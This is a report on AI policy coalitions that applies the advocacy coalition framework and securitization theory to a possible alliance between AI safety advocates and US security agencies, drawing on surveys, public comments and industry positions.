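# Coalitions in AI policy and the alliance between safety advocates and security agencies

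## How political scientists map policy alliances

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety advocates are people and organisations whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. They publish research, run campaigns and brief legislators, but they cannot make binding rules or order a company to open its computers to inspectors. Security agencies are a state's defence, intelligence and cybersecurity bodies. In the United States these are chiefly the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. They have budgets, legal powers and access to presidents that no advocacy group can match.

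Advocates who worry about an AI catastrophe could ally with security agencies, which can support rules on testing AI models or guarding them against theft. But these agencies also use AI for war and espionage, and they will probably want something in return for their help. To judge that exchange, it helps to know what partners in such alliances usually concede to each other and whether they are still partners five years later. Political scientists have studied these questions since the 1980s, largely in environmental and energy policy. One of their most widely used theories, the advocacy coalition framework (ACF), explains policy through competition between groups of allies over a decade or more.

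### Subsystems, beliefs and coalitions

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised the advocacy coalition framework (ACF) because they were unhappy with the usual picture of policymaking as a series of stages, from agenda to decision to implementation. That picture explained little about what caused policy to move from one stage to the next. They also wanted a theory that gave scientific information a larger role and dropped economists' assumption that people are perfectly rational. Weible and Nohrstedt describe the framework in *The advocacy coalition framework*.

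The basic unit is the policy subsystem, which consists of everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one topic in one territory. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the "iron triangle" of legislative committees, agencies and interest groups. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith added scientists, consultants, journalists, companies and non-profits. Subsystems can nest and overlap. Californian AI policy sits inside American AI policy, which overlaps with defence policy. This overlap matters for the alliance because security agencies do most of their work in defence policy and have older allies there.

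People cannot process everything that happens in a subsystem, so they filter it through beliefs, which the ACF sorts into three layers:

- **Deep core beliefs** are general values and views of human nature. They apply to every topic and hardly ever change.
- **Policy core beliefs** are basic positions on one topic, such as what the main danger is and who should have authority over it.
- **Secondary beliefs** concern particular instruments, thresholds and budgets.

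A safety advocate and an NSA official might both support a bill that requires companies to test new AI models for hacking ability before release. The advocate worries that a model that can break into computers might one day escape its developer's control, while the official worries that a foreign intelligence service might steal the model and use it against American networks. They share a secondary belief, that companies should run the test, but differ in their policy core beliefs about the main danger and, quite likely, about who should see the results.

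That difference determines what kind of alliance they have. The ACF defines an advocacy coalition as a group of actors, inside and outside government, who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to turn them into policy. Coordination can be strong, with members carrying out joint plans, or weak, with each only adjusting to what the others are doing. The advocate and the official coordinate, but their policy core beliefs differ, so their alliance on a single measure is called a short-term coalition. Most subsystems that researchers have examined hold between one and five advocacy coalitions. Sometimes one coalition dominates a subsystem for long periods against weak or disorganised opposition.

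Each member of a coalition could leave the work to the rest, but the advocacy coalition framework (ACF) gives three reasons why members coordinate anyway. Shared beliefs make cooperation easier, weak coordination takes little effort, and members tend to exaggerate the power and malice of their opponents, which the ACF calls the devil shift. People remember losses more vividly than gains, so after a few defeats the other side looks stronger and nastier than it is, and doing nothing looks more dangerous. This holds a coalition together but distorts its judgement. A safety advocate could make this mistake by refusing any dealings with the military, or by seeing AI companies as so sinister that any enemy of theirs seems an acceptable ally.

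Policy brokers stand between the coalitions, and their main concern is to limit conflict and reach a reasonable settlement. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith insisted that a person's employer does not reveal whether they are a broker, so researchers have to watch what people do. A government testing body with a neutral-sounding charter, for example, may be a broker or may belong to a coalition.

### What an agency brings

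The ACF lists six resources that coalitions use to win: formal legal authority, public opinion, information, mobilizable supporters, money and skilful leadership. Safety advocates have plenty of information, at least about how AI models behave, and some money. Security agencies have much more money and different information, such as intelligence on foreign programmes. They add fewer mobilizable supporters, and intelligence agencies are poorly suited to working with street campaigns.

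Legal authority is the resource that advocates most lack. Heinmiller (2023), in *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change*, ties the chance of major change to veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a decision requires. If the coalition defending the status quo controls a veto player, the procedural routes to major change are closed. Otherwise, major change is possible but not guaranteed. Advocates considering an agency as an ally should therefore ask whether it holds a veto or can influence someone who does, because a prestigious agency with no hold over the relevant decision is less useful than it looks.

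### Four paths to policy change

The ACF distinguishes minor change, which affects secondary matters, from major change, which alters the policy core. Congress would be making a minor change if it added a reporting deadline to an existing testing programme, and a major one if it gave a public authority the power to forbid the training of a dangerous model. Safety advocates need this distinction when they assess what an alliance has gained them, because many minor changes can still leave the direction of policy unchanged.

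Two of the four paths by which change can come are external events, such as a war or a change of government, and internal events, which happen within the subsystem, such as a serious accident with an AI model. The main difference is that after an internal event, people look harder for someone inside the subsystem to blame or credit.

Learning is a slower path, in which coalition members change their views through experience and evidence. According to the theory, opponents are more likely to learn from each other when their conflict is moderate, since people ignore a dispute that hardly matters and defend their positions when too much is at stake. A respected forum that follows professional norms also helps, as do quantitative measures that both sides accept. Testers can count how many security flaws a model exploits, but they have no comparable agreed measure of how likely humans are to lose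 control of it. Advocates and agencies should therefore find it easier to learn from each other about hacking than about loss of control, the danger advocates most want agencies to take seriously.

Negotiated agreement is the remaining path. Its most important condition is a "hurting stalemate", in which both coalitions find the present situation unacceptable and have no other way to get what they want. A security agency often has other options, such as writing requirements into its own contracts or asking for a classified programme, which give it less reason to compromise.

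In the Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF), no path to major policy change is enough by itself. A coalition has to exploit the opening it creates, and Weible and Nohrstedt concede that the theory explains little about how coalitions do this. The ACF also predicts that the core of a policy will survive as long as the coalition that introduced it stays in power, unless a higher level of government imposes a change.

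### Five predictions about the alliance

The Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF) has five main hypotheses about coalitions. Each has a consequence for safety advocates who work with a security agency, although Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith did not have AI in mind.

1. **When policy core beliefs are in dispute, the line-up of allies and opponents stays fairly stable for a decade or so.** An agency that works with advocates on one bill will probably stand with its old allies on the next big controversy.
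2. **Members of a coalition agree substantially on the policy core and less on secondary matters.** This works as a test. If the partners name different main dangers and different rightful authorities, they have a short-term coalition, however many thresholds they agree on.
3. **Actors give up secondary beliefs before they admit weaknesses in their policy core.** This is the most useful of the five in a negotiation. An agency may concede a stricter threshold or a longer testing period. It is much less likely to concede that AI might be too dangerous for its own use, or that a civilian body should have the last word. Advocates who win the threshold have not converted anyone. The same rule applies to advocates, who should expect to pay in secondary matters first and should know beforehand which of their positions are core.
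4. **Within a coalition, administrative agencies usually take more moderate positions than their interest-group allies.** An agency must live with a rule after it passes, and it answers to politicians of more than one view. Advocates should expect it to support a milder version of whatever they propose.
5. **Leaders of purposive groups have less freedom in what they say than leaders of material groups.** Purposive groups exist for a cause, material groups for their members' economic interests. The head of a safety charity who praises a military programme may lose staff and donors, where a trade association would barely notice. Part of the price of the alliance therefore falls inside the advocates' own camp.

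The fourth prediction compares an agency with the interest groups in its own coalition. If a security agency is in a coalition with defence contractors and with analysts who want to outpace China, the hypothesis predicts that the agency will be more moderate than they are. It does not imply that the agency's position is close to that of safety advocates.

### How well the predictions have held up

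Weible and Nohrstedt cite some studies that found stable coalition membership and others that found defections. In *The Politics of Hydraulic Fracturing*, Moyson used several hundred newspaper articles to compare fracking disputes across countries. Public agencies were less moderate than the theory predicts, and they differed from one another. But where agencies were moderate, their moderation was associated with policy compromise. These differences are a reason to study the particular agency, and perhaps the office within it, before counting on its moderation.

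The best long-term test of whether coalitions are stable comes from car pollution policy. Earlier research had found both lasting and brief coalitions. In *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, Zafonte and Sabatier (2004) suspected that these findings differed partly because of method. Few researchers had followed one field systematically for long, and most had not separated disputes over fundamental interests from disputes over secondary ones. Zafonte and Sabatier coded what organisations said in testimony about car pollution over 26 years, from 1963 to 1989. With some exceptions, the coalitions of interest groups, legislators, local governments and agencies stayed relatively stable, even through the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the elections of 1980, either of which could have broken them up.

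What does this imply for an alliance without shared core beliefs? If an oil crisis and a change of president did not rearrange the coalitions, a joint campaign for one bill is unlikely to. The partners will probably return to their usual allies when a fundamental question comes up. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader gives a glimpse of what such a partnership can look like in the same field. Nader, in *An Unhealthy Alliance Perhaps?*, described Congress one June under siege from lobbyists for the car companies and for the United Auto Workers, the union of the companies' own employees. A car maker and its union are opponents over wages, but a rule that hurts car sales can threaten both. That common interest reaches as far as the rule and gives neither side a claim on the other at the next pay round. (One column about one month is an illustration, and it does not show how long the partnership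 lasted.)

Zafonte and Sabatier also found little support for the ACF's claim that broad beliefs are more stable than narrow secondary ones. If that holds elsewhere, the third prediction is weaker. An agency's agreement on a testing threshold might last about as long as its views on who should have authority, so an alliance on secondary matters could last longer than the ACF suggests. Advocates also couldn't assume that their own core beliefs will last merely because they are core.

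More recently, Kammerer and Ingold (2025) reported similar findings in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*. They followed the main actors in Swiss climate policy through three periods over almost two decades, using surveys of who worked with whom and records of what each believed. Actors chose partners who already agreed with them, as the ACF predicts. But working together also made partners more alike, even in their policy core beliefs. Kammerer and Ingold suggest that years of bargaining over secondary matters may bring partners' fundamental beliefs closer together.

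I would be good news for safety advocates if agencies did the moving.

The finding does not show which of two actors shifted, because their similarity rises either way. A small charity that spends five years in meetings with a defence ministry may adopt the ministry's view of the main danger. Swiss climate policy is also made fairly openly, and nobody has shown that the effect holds between partners who keep secrets from each other.

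AI policy is also harder to map because it is young. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) calls a subsystem nascent when the issue is new, few or no policies deal with it, and it is unclear which level of government is responsible. The paper treats this as a matter of degree. American AI policy is no longer brand new, but the federal government and the states still dispute who should regulate what. The few earlier studies of nascent subsystems could not confirm some of the ACF's key assumptions. Beliefs in these subsystems tend to be fluid, and researchers expect "coalitions of convenience", in which people may work together because they have a common enemy or because one has resources the other needs. Shared belief doesn't fully explain coordination in older fields either. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche,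 Dütschke and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 documents on the ACF, found that trust and access to resources also matter.

In a young subsystem, an agency's position on AI may still be open to persuasion, which gives safety advocates a reason to make contact early. For the same reason, the agency's present friendliness is weaker evidence of where it will stand later.

### Securitization

The ACF treats actors' views of the main danger as beliefs they already hold. Securitization theory looks instead at what happens when someone persuades others to see an issue as a threat to survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who gave the theory its best-known form in 1998, define securitization as presenting an issue as such a threat so that exceptional measures, including secrecy, become acceptable.

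In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) describe securitization as a process that begins when someone with standing, the "securitizing actor", claims that something valuable, the "referent object", faces an existential threat and calls for extraordinary measures. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. Securitization succeeds when the audience is persuaded, whether or not the threat is real, so an audience can reject a claim about a real threat or accept emergency powers to counter an imaginary one.

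Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two forms. Both differ from normal politics, in which people weigh an issue against other things they value and compromise.

In *threat-based* securitization, a speaker names an adversary and a direct harm to justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. For example, a senator might argue that China will defeat the United States with AI unless American laboratories work under military guard.

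*Risk-based* securitization focuses on conditions that could lead to harm later, often without identifying an enemy, and justifies precautions and safety margins. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example. They coded its language and found that "risk" and "regulation" dominated. The order treated national security as at stake, but its remedies were mostly preventive.

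Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The thing to be protected in that case is all of humanity, and the natural remedy is cooperation between governments, including rivals.

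These terms describe the policy core difference in the imaginary testing bill more precisely. The safety advocate wants to protect humanity, and the NSA official has a legal duty to protect the United States. The two aims can coincide for a long time, since a stolen model that attacks power stations is bad for both. They conflict when a measure would make everyone safer but reduce American advantage, or the reverse. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, note that the two kinds of securitization can operate together but that an emphasis on national security often clashes with the needs of global security.

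### What the framework cannot decide

The Advocacy Coalition Framework can give an advocate reason to expect that an agency will give up a threshold more readily than its authority, and that the partnership may not outlast the bill. It does not address whether the bill was worth having. Weible and Nohrstedt limit the framework to description and explanation, and leave open how scholars might use it to advise people on reaching better outcomes for society.

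Part of the gap is about values. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely within a few years may accept a lot of military influence to reduce that risk modestly, while someone who fears militarised AI more will refuse the same terms. Another part is about facts the theory doesn't cover. The ACF measures success by whether a coalition's beliefs become policy, but a law can match its sponsors' beliefs and still fail to make any AI model safer, so judging the alliance requires knowing what the resulting measures did.

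Researchers using the Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF) are meant to study a policy subsystem for ten years or more, so that they can see how policies turn out and how opponents respond. But AI models change substantially within months. An advocate who has to decide this year whether to work with an agency cannot wait for ten years of evidence and has to rely on evidence from older policy fields.

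## Who wants what in American AI policy

The simplest way to divide American AI policy is between people who want the government to regulate AI companies and people who want it to leave them alone. Political scientists who applied the Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF) to the Biden years found roughly this division, with one coalition favouring minimal regulation on libertarian grounds and another wanting stricter controls on ethical grounds. They concluded that the first had mostly got its way.

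A map like this has no obvious place for a security agency, or for a safety advocate who wants both strict rules for AI companies and limits on the chips China can buy. An advocate looking for allies needs a more detailed map.

### Two coalitions or more?

The largest body of evidence dates from early 2025, when the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for AI policy. The White House published 10,068 replies. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a language model to sort the whole set into six "worldviews", with up to two per reply. Accelerationists want speed and deregulation. Open AI innovators want freely available models and data. Responsible AI advocates want fair and transparent systems, mostly through voluntary standards. Public interest advocates are mainly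 concerned with civil rights, and safety advocates with catastrophic risk. National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

The researchers discarded 485 replies as unserious, vague or off-topic. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else, a category that includes both private citizens and large companies such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase.

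Members of an advocacy coalition coordinate, and separate letters can't show coordination, so the six worldviews can't be treated as six coalitions. The sorting was also rough, since the two language models the researchers compared disagreed about worldviews roughly 15% of the time. The hawkish label reflects vocabulary as well as belief, because the instructions told the model to apply it to any reply that stressed American leadership in international competition. Almost every company did that in 2025, because the executive order behind the plan had asked for American leadership. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google on a "global AI competition" and OpenAI on the need to "strengthen American national security".

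The close reading is more useful than the counts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, appeared among both the safety advocates and the hawks, which a map with only two camps can't show.

Wang (2024), in *Game changer*, mapped the arguments in congressional testimony and AI manifestos from 2023 and also found more than two groups, including several "pro-tech" groups and several "pro-rights" ones. The pro-rights label covers both human rights and safety, although the people behind those two causes often keep apart. AI safety researchers began with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, while AI ethics researchers work on fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems do now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses data on research networks to argue that the divide between them is structural. *Studying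 People to Study AI* (2026) cites four ways in which researchers in the two fields deal with each other: they confront one another, ignore one another, coexist separately, or try to bridge the divide.

Where people work is also a poor guide to what they believe. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis on the European Union's AI Act, Lake (2026) found clusters of belief that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities.

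Two coalitions are probably enough to describe the fight over whether to regulate AI companies at all. Debates about China, secrecy or military use require more, because people on the same side of the regulation fight disagree on those issues.

### Is the field too young?

American AI policy has hardly existed as a separate field for a decade, so nobody can yet use it to test the ACF's claim that coalitions stay stable for that long. *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics* (Stewart, Mullins and Greitens, 2025) studies 130 comments that the Biden White House received in 2021 and 2022 on facial recognition and similar technology. It treats the subsystem as nascent, with no clear coalitions, and points out that most mature subsystems have had more than a decade to form them.

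The states offer a longer look. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found a good deal of cooperation between the parties from 2019 to 2022, because neither party yet owned the issue. That window narrowed once AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already had positions and lobbyists began to coordinate. (The survey is thin evidence by itself. Of 7,355 legislators who got the email, 129 took part, and they answered before ChatGPT existed.)

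A useful idea for safety advocates is "subsystem shopping", which means choosing which established policy field to bring a new issue to, based on where the politics are friendliest. Taking AI safety to the defence committees of Congress is an example. The annual defence bill passes reliably and already contains AI provisions, including one that set up a Pentagon steering committee on future AI. But newcomers have to fit in around the coalitions already there.

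Partisan divisions show signs of hardening at the federal level too. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* still lists common ground between the Biden and Trump administrations, but it also calls AI policy "an ideologically polarized battleground".

Individual actors can still change their positions even as the divide between the parties hardens. OpenAI warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy" in its reply on the Action Plan. Eighteen months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed a rival's proposal to slow AI development and regulate the industry. Perhaps OpenAI changed its mind, or perhaps welcoming a proposal commits it to little. Either way, I would not assume that any company will hold its current position for ten years.

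### What each group believes

The table sorts the beliefs of seven groups into the ACF's three layers. Few groups write down their deep core beliefs, so the first column of beliefs is inferred from their arguments.

| Group | Deep core | Policy core: main danger and rightful authority | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Humanity's survival comes before economic or national gain | AI that people cannot control; a public body that can stop its development | Mandatory tests, red lines |
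| Civil-rights and accountability groups | Equality, democratic control | Discrimination and surveillance; courts and the affected public | Bias audits, redress, open procurement |
| China hawks | American power is worth protecting | A Chinese lead; the federal government | Chip export controls, guarding models against theft |
| Security agencies | Duty to defend the state | Adversaries who use AI; the chain of command | Testing, secure computing, human control of nuclear weapons |
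| AI companies | Technology brings progress | Falling behind, conflicting rules; one federal rule-maker | Infrastructure, voluntary standards |
| Opponents of regulation | Free enterprise | Rules that crush start-ups; courts, after harm has happened | Liability for misuse, overriding state laws |
| Populists of left and right | Ordinary people should not pay for an elite's gains | Lost jobs, stolen creative work; legislatures | Copyright protection, limits or a halt |

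Safety advocates ask for the largest change in who has authority. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites two of their campaigns. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The other campaign, which has more than 300 signatories, seeks a binding international agreement on red lines for AI. If fully carried out, either proposal would have to bind armies as well as companies.

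Civil-rights groups define safety differently. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of such groups, wrote to the White House about wrongful arrests, refused loans and lower-quality healthcare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, wanted the public to have a say before agencies buy AI tools. Carvão and colleagues interpret these groups' replies as rejecting national security as the main way of thinking about AI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, similarly complains that federal AI investment lacks a coherent vision of the public good. Of all their allies, safety advocates are most likely to lose these groups by working with security agencies, because the groups exist partly to fight surveillance.

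China hawks agree with many safety advocates on policy tools but disagree with each other about one of the biggest, export controls. Anthropic told the White House that the theft of a single advanced model could "collapse the export control regime", and it wanted limits on exporting both chips and certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Meta, which also wrote about American strength and publishes the weights of some of its models, claimed that controls on open weights would help China.

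Security agencies want different things from AI because they have different jobs. The Department of Defense buys and uses AI, and it wrote in its January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June the president directed it by memorandum to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to bring in advanced models faster. The NSA protects networks, so it has a more direct interest in finding flaws in models before someone else does. This is a guess based only on the agencies' duties, but an advocate for stricter testing may get a better hearing at the NSA than from an office with a deadline for fielding new systems.

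AI companies agree that the United States should lead in AI, but they disagree on most other policy questions. In 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, Microsoft and IBM stressed trust and voluntary standards, and Anthropic asked for mandatory tests. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed regulation most strongly. It wanted the government to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors" and otherwise leave developers alone.

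Populists' views are the hardest to document. The closest record in the Action Plan replies is a set of 463 comments deeply hostile to the way AI is developing. The commenters accused AI companies of stealing creative work and predicted job losses, and some wanted a halt. The comments aren't sorted by party, and joint left-right campaigns against AI companies have grown since.

### How far security practitioners agree with safety advocates

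Officials write strategies to please their superiors, so it helps to ask them in confidence what they think. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did this between April and July 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report answers from 111 people, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Department of Defense and 21% in the intelligence agencies.

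Some of their answers could have come from safety advocates. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both highly autonomous and general-purpose, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI weapons.

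But their view of the main danger sounds like that of security officials. When asked for the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% named misuse by adversaries and 39% named people gradually handing over control to AI systems. The focus on national security favours the first answer, but the gap is large. When asked about speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next 50 years below 1%.

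In the survey's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But that majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a usable answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Of the 56, 45% put the risk above their own limit, and another 16% put it in the same range.

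The sample has problems too. The institute recruited through professional networks, so people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, a safety advocate, supported the project. I think the survey is good evidence that a safety advocate can find sympathetic people in and around the security agencies, but weak evidence of how common they are. It is no evidence of whether they persuade their colleagues, and the Department of Defense adopted its strategy on speed the same year.

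Respondents agreed more about particular uses of AI. Almost all (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56% opposed lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. Support was lowest for ruling out mass surveillance with AI, at 52%.

### Seven actors, six questions

Researchers who use the ACF often code what each actor wants and compute how much each pair agrees. The small example here shows how the method works and how easily it can go wrong. The coding is this report's own. A dash means the source in the last column records no position, though the actor may have stated one elsewhere.

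| Actor | Binding federal standards | Chip limits on China | Keep US lead even if testing suffers | Public test results | Company limits on military use | Keep state laws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | for | – | against | – | – | – | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
| Anthropic | for | for | against | – | for | – | Carvão and colleagues; on military use, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
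| Leadership Conference | for | – | against | for | – | – | Carvão and colleagues |
| EFF | for | – | – | for | – | for | Carvão and colleagues |
| Meta | against | – | for | – | – | against | Carvão and colleagues |
| Andreessen Horowitz | against | – | for | – | – | against | Carvão and colleagues |
| Department of Defense | – | – | for | – | against | – | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |

Some of these codings are generous. The Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on superintelligence, and I count that as support for binding standards. The Leadership Conference wanted audits and clear documentation, and EFF wanted open procurement, which is close to publishing test results but not the same. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz presented regulation as a threat in a race that America must win, but they never wrote that testing should be weakened. I based the military-use coding on the breakdown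 of contract talks between Anthropic and the Department in early 2026 over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

A pair's score is the percentage of questions on which the two actors agree, counting only questions where both have a position. Anthropic and the Department both have positions on two questions and disagree on both, so they score 0%. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz agree on all three questions where both have a position, so they score 100%.

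| | Anthropic | Leadership Conference | EFF | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| Anthropic | | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| Leadership Conference | | | 2/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| EFF | | | | 0/2 | 0/2 | none |
| Meta | | | | | 3/3 | 1/1 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | | | | | | 1/1 |

Every pair scores either 100% or 0%, and two perfect blocs appear, with the Department of Defense on the side of the deregulators. This result is not credible, even though it appears to strongly confirm the two-camp map.

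More than half of the cells (22 of 42) are dashes, so most scores rest on one or two questions. The Department's disagreement with the Future of Life Institute comes from a single sentence in a strategy document. If the Department also supported chip limits, its score with Anthropic would rise from 0% to 33%. Safety advocates and security hawks are most likely to agree on chip limits, but that question affects no score here because only Anthropic has a coded position on it. The scores also depend on how agreement is counted. Out of all six questions, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz agree on 50%, and Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute on 33%. The company positions date from early 2025 and the Department's from 2026.

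Safety advocates and the Department are opposed on the two questions closest to the policy core: whether speed comes before safety, and whether anyone outside the chain of command may set limits. So any agreement between them will probably be about chips, theft or testing.

### Who holds which resources

AI companies have the best access to legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, and the overwhelming majority of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Companies also control most of the information about their own models. Security agencies have authority and budgets, but many of the practitioners surveyed complained that the government lacks the expertise to test AI systems independently and has to take the companies' word. Safety advocates who know how to test models therefore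 have expertise that agencies need.

Public support is more scattered. Civil-rights groups have members and experience in court, but less money than the companies. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, describes three ways people present AI to policymakers, as an economic, geopolitical or ethical issue. If an advocate switches to the geopolitical framing to reach a defence committee, supporters who came for the ethical one may lose interest.

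The AI industry funds election campaigning on both sides of the debate over AI rules. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million to help candidates who oppose strict AI rules. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.) In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards. The safety side depends heavily on Anthropic, which itself sells AI.

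That dependence became more awkward during 2026, as people inside the industry began to ask for a slowdown. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already complained that government was slow, comparing political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September he called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulation, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

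In November, Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, has opposed these ideas from the start. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for something in return. He argues that product liability should discipline them, not a system of government approval. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech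 is safe* (2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that after the November plan he spoke of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

The charge has some merit. In October Sacks objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces his post, in which he allows that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warns that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. By most estimates GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023, so the worry about smaller companies is fair. But it concerns a secondary belief, and a higher threshold would address it.

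In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the criticism from the pro-regulation side. Karpf thinks an unrestrained race between a few companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But a slowdown can benefit the company in the lead, and Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed one.

None of this shows that the danger is imaginary. A government power to block training would affect Anthropic before any start-up, so it would be an odd thing to request out of pure self-interest. Sacks's alternative, liability, is also flawed because it applies only after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. When a company has a stake in the rules, it is sensible to have someone else set the thresholds and run the tests. Several of the security practitioners wanted this too, and one warned that officials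 who rely on industry claims let companies "shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest".

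## The case for working with security agencies

Safety advocates who favour working with security agencies usually start from dangers that already fall within an agency's job, such as the theft of an AI model's weights. A spy who copies the weights has the whole model without paying for the research or the chips, and can remove any safeguards its developer added. The NSA routinely protects secret files from foreign spies, which no safety charity can do.

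### Theft, hacking and biological weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the theft argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI fired him that April after he raised security concerns, according to a course page from Aalborg University. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, so he has a financial stake in his forecasts.

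In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguishes a model's weights from "algorithmic secrets", the techniques companies use to build it. He expects weights to matter most once models can do AI research themselves. The techniques matter sooner because companies are inventing them now, and he estimates that keeping them could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

Security matters to safety because a lead gives developers time. American developers who are one or two years ahead can stop to fix a model that behaves strangely, but if they are only one or two months ahead, they will be afraid to stop. Aschenbrenner's worst case is a theft just before AI starts to speed up AI research, which would wipe out the lead when developers most need it. His argument assumes that whoever is ahead would use the lead for safety, which he can't guarantee.

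An article in War on the Rocks (2025) also argues for military-grade protection. One of its examples is an attack in which hackers work out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Outsiders can't check that claim, but an intelligence agency might be able to, which is another reason to involve one.

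*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI with the skills of an expert hacker or virologist would make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. Governments already have agencies that employ people to defend against hacking and biological weapons.

### What the agencies would add

Aschenbrenner thinks companies could fend off ordinary economic espionage alone, but not a determined state. To defend against a state, he wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, staff who accept constant monitoring, prison for leakers, and regular attempts by the NSA to break in. Much of this requires legal powers that companies lack. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution paper (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), cites RAND Corporation researchers who concluded that the highest level of protection "does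 not seem feasible without significant government assistance".

Agencies don't always keep secrets safe, though. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

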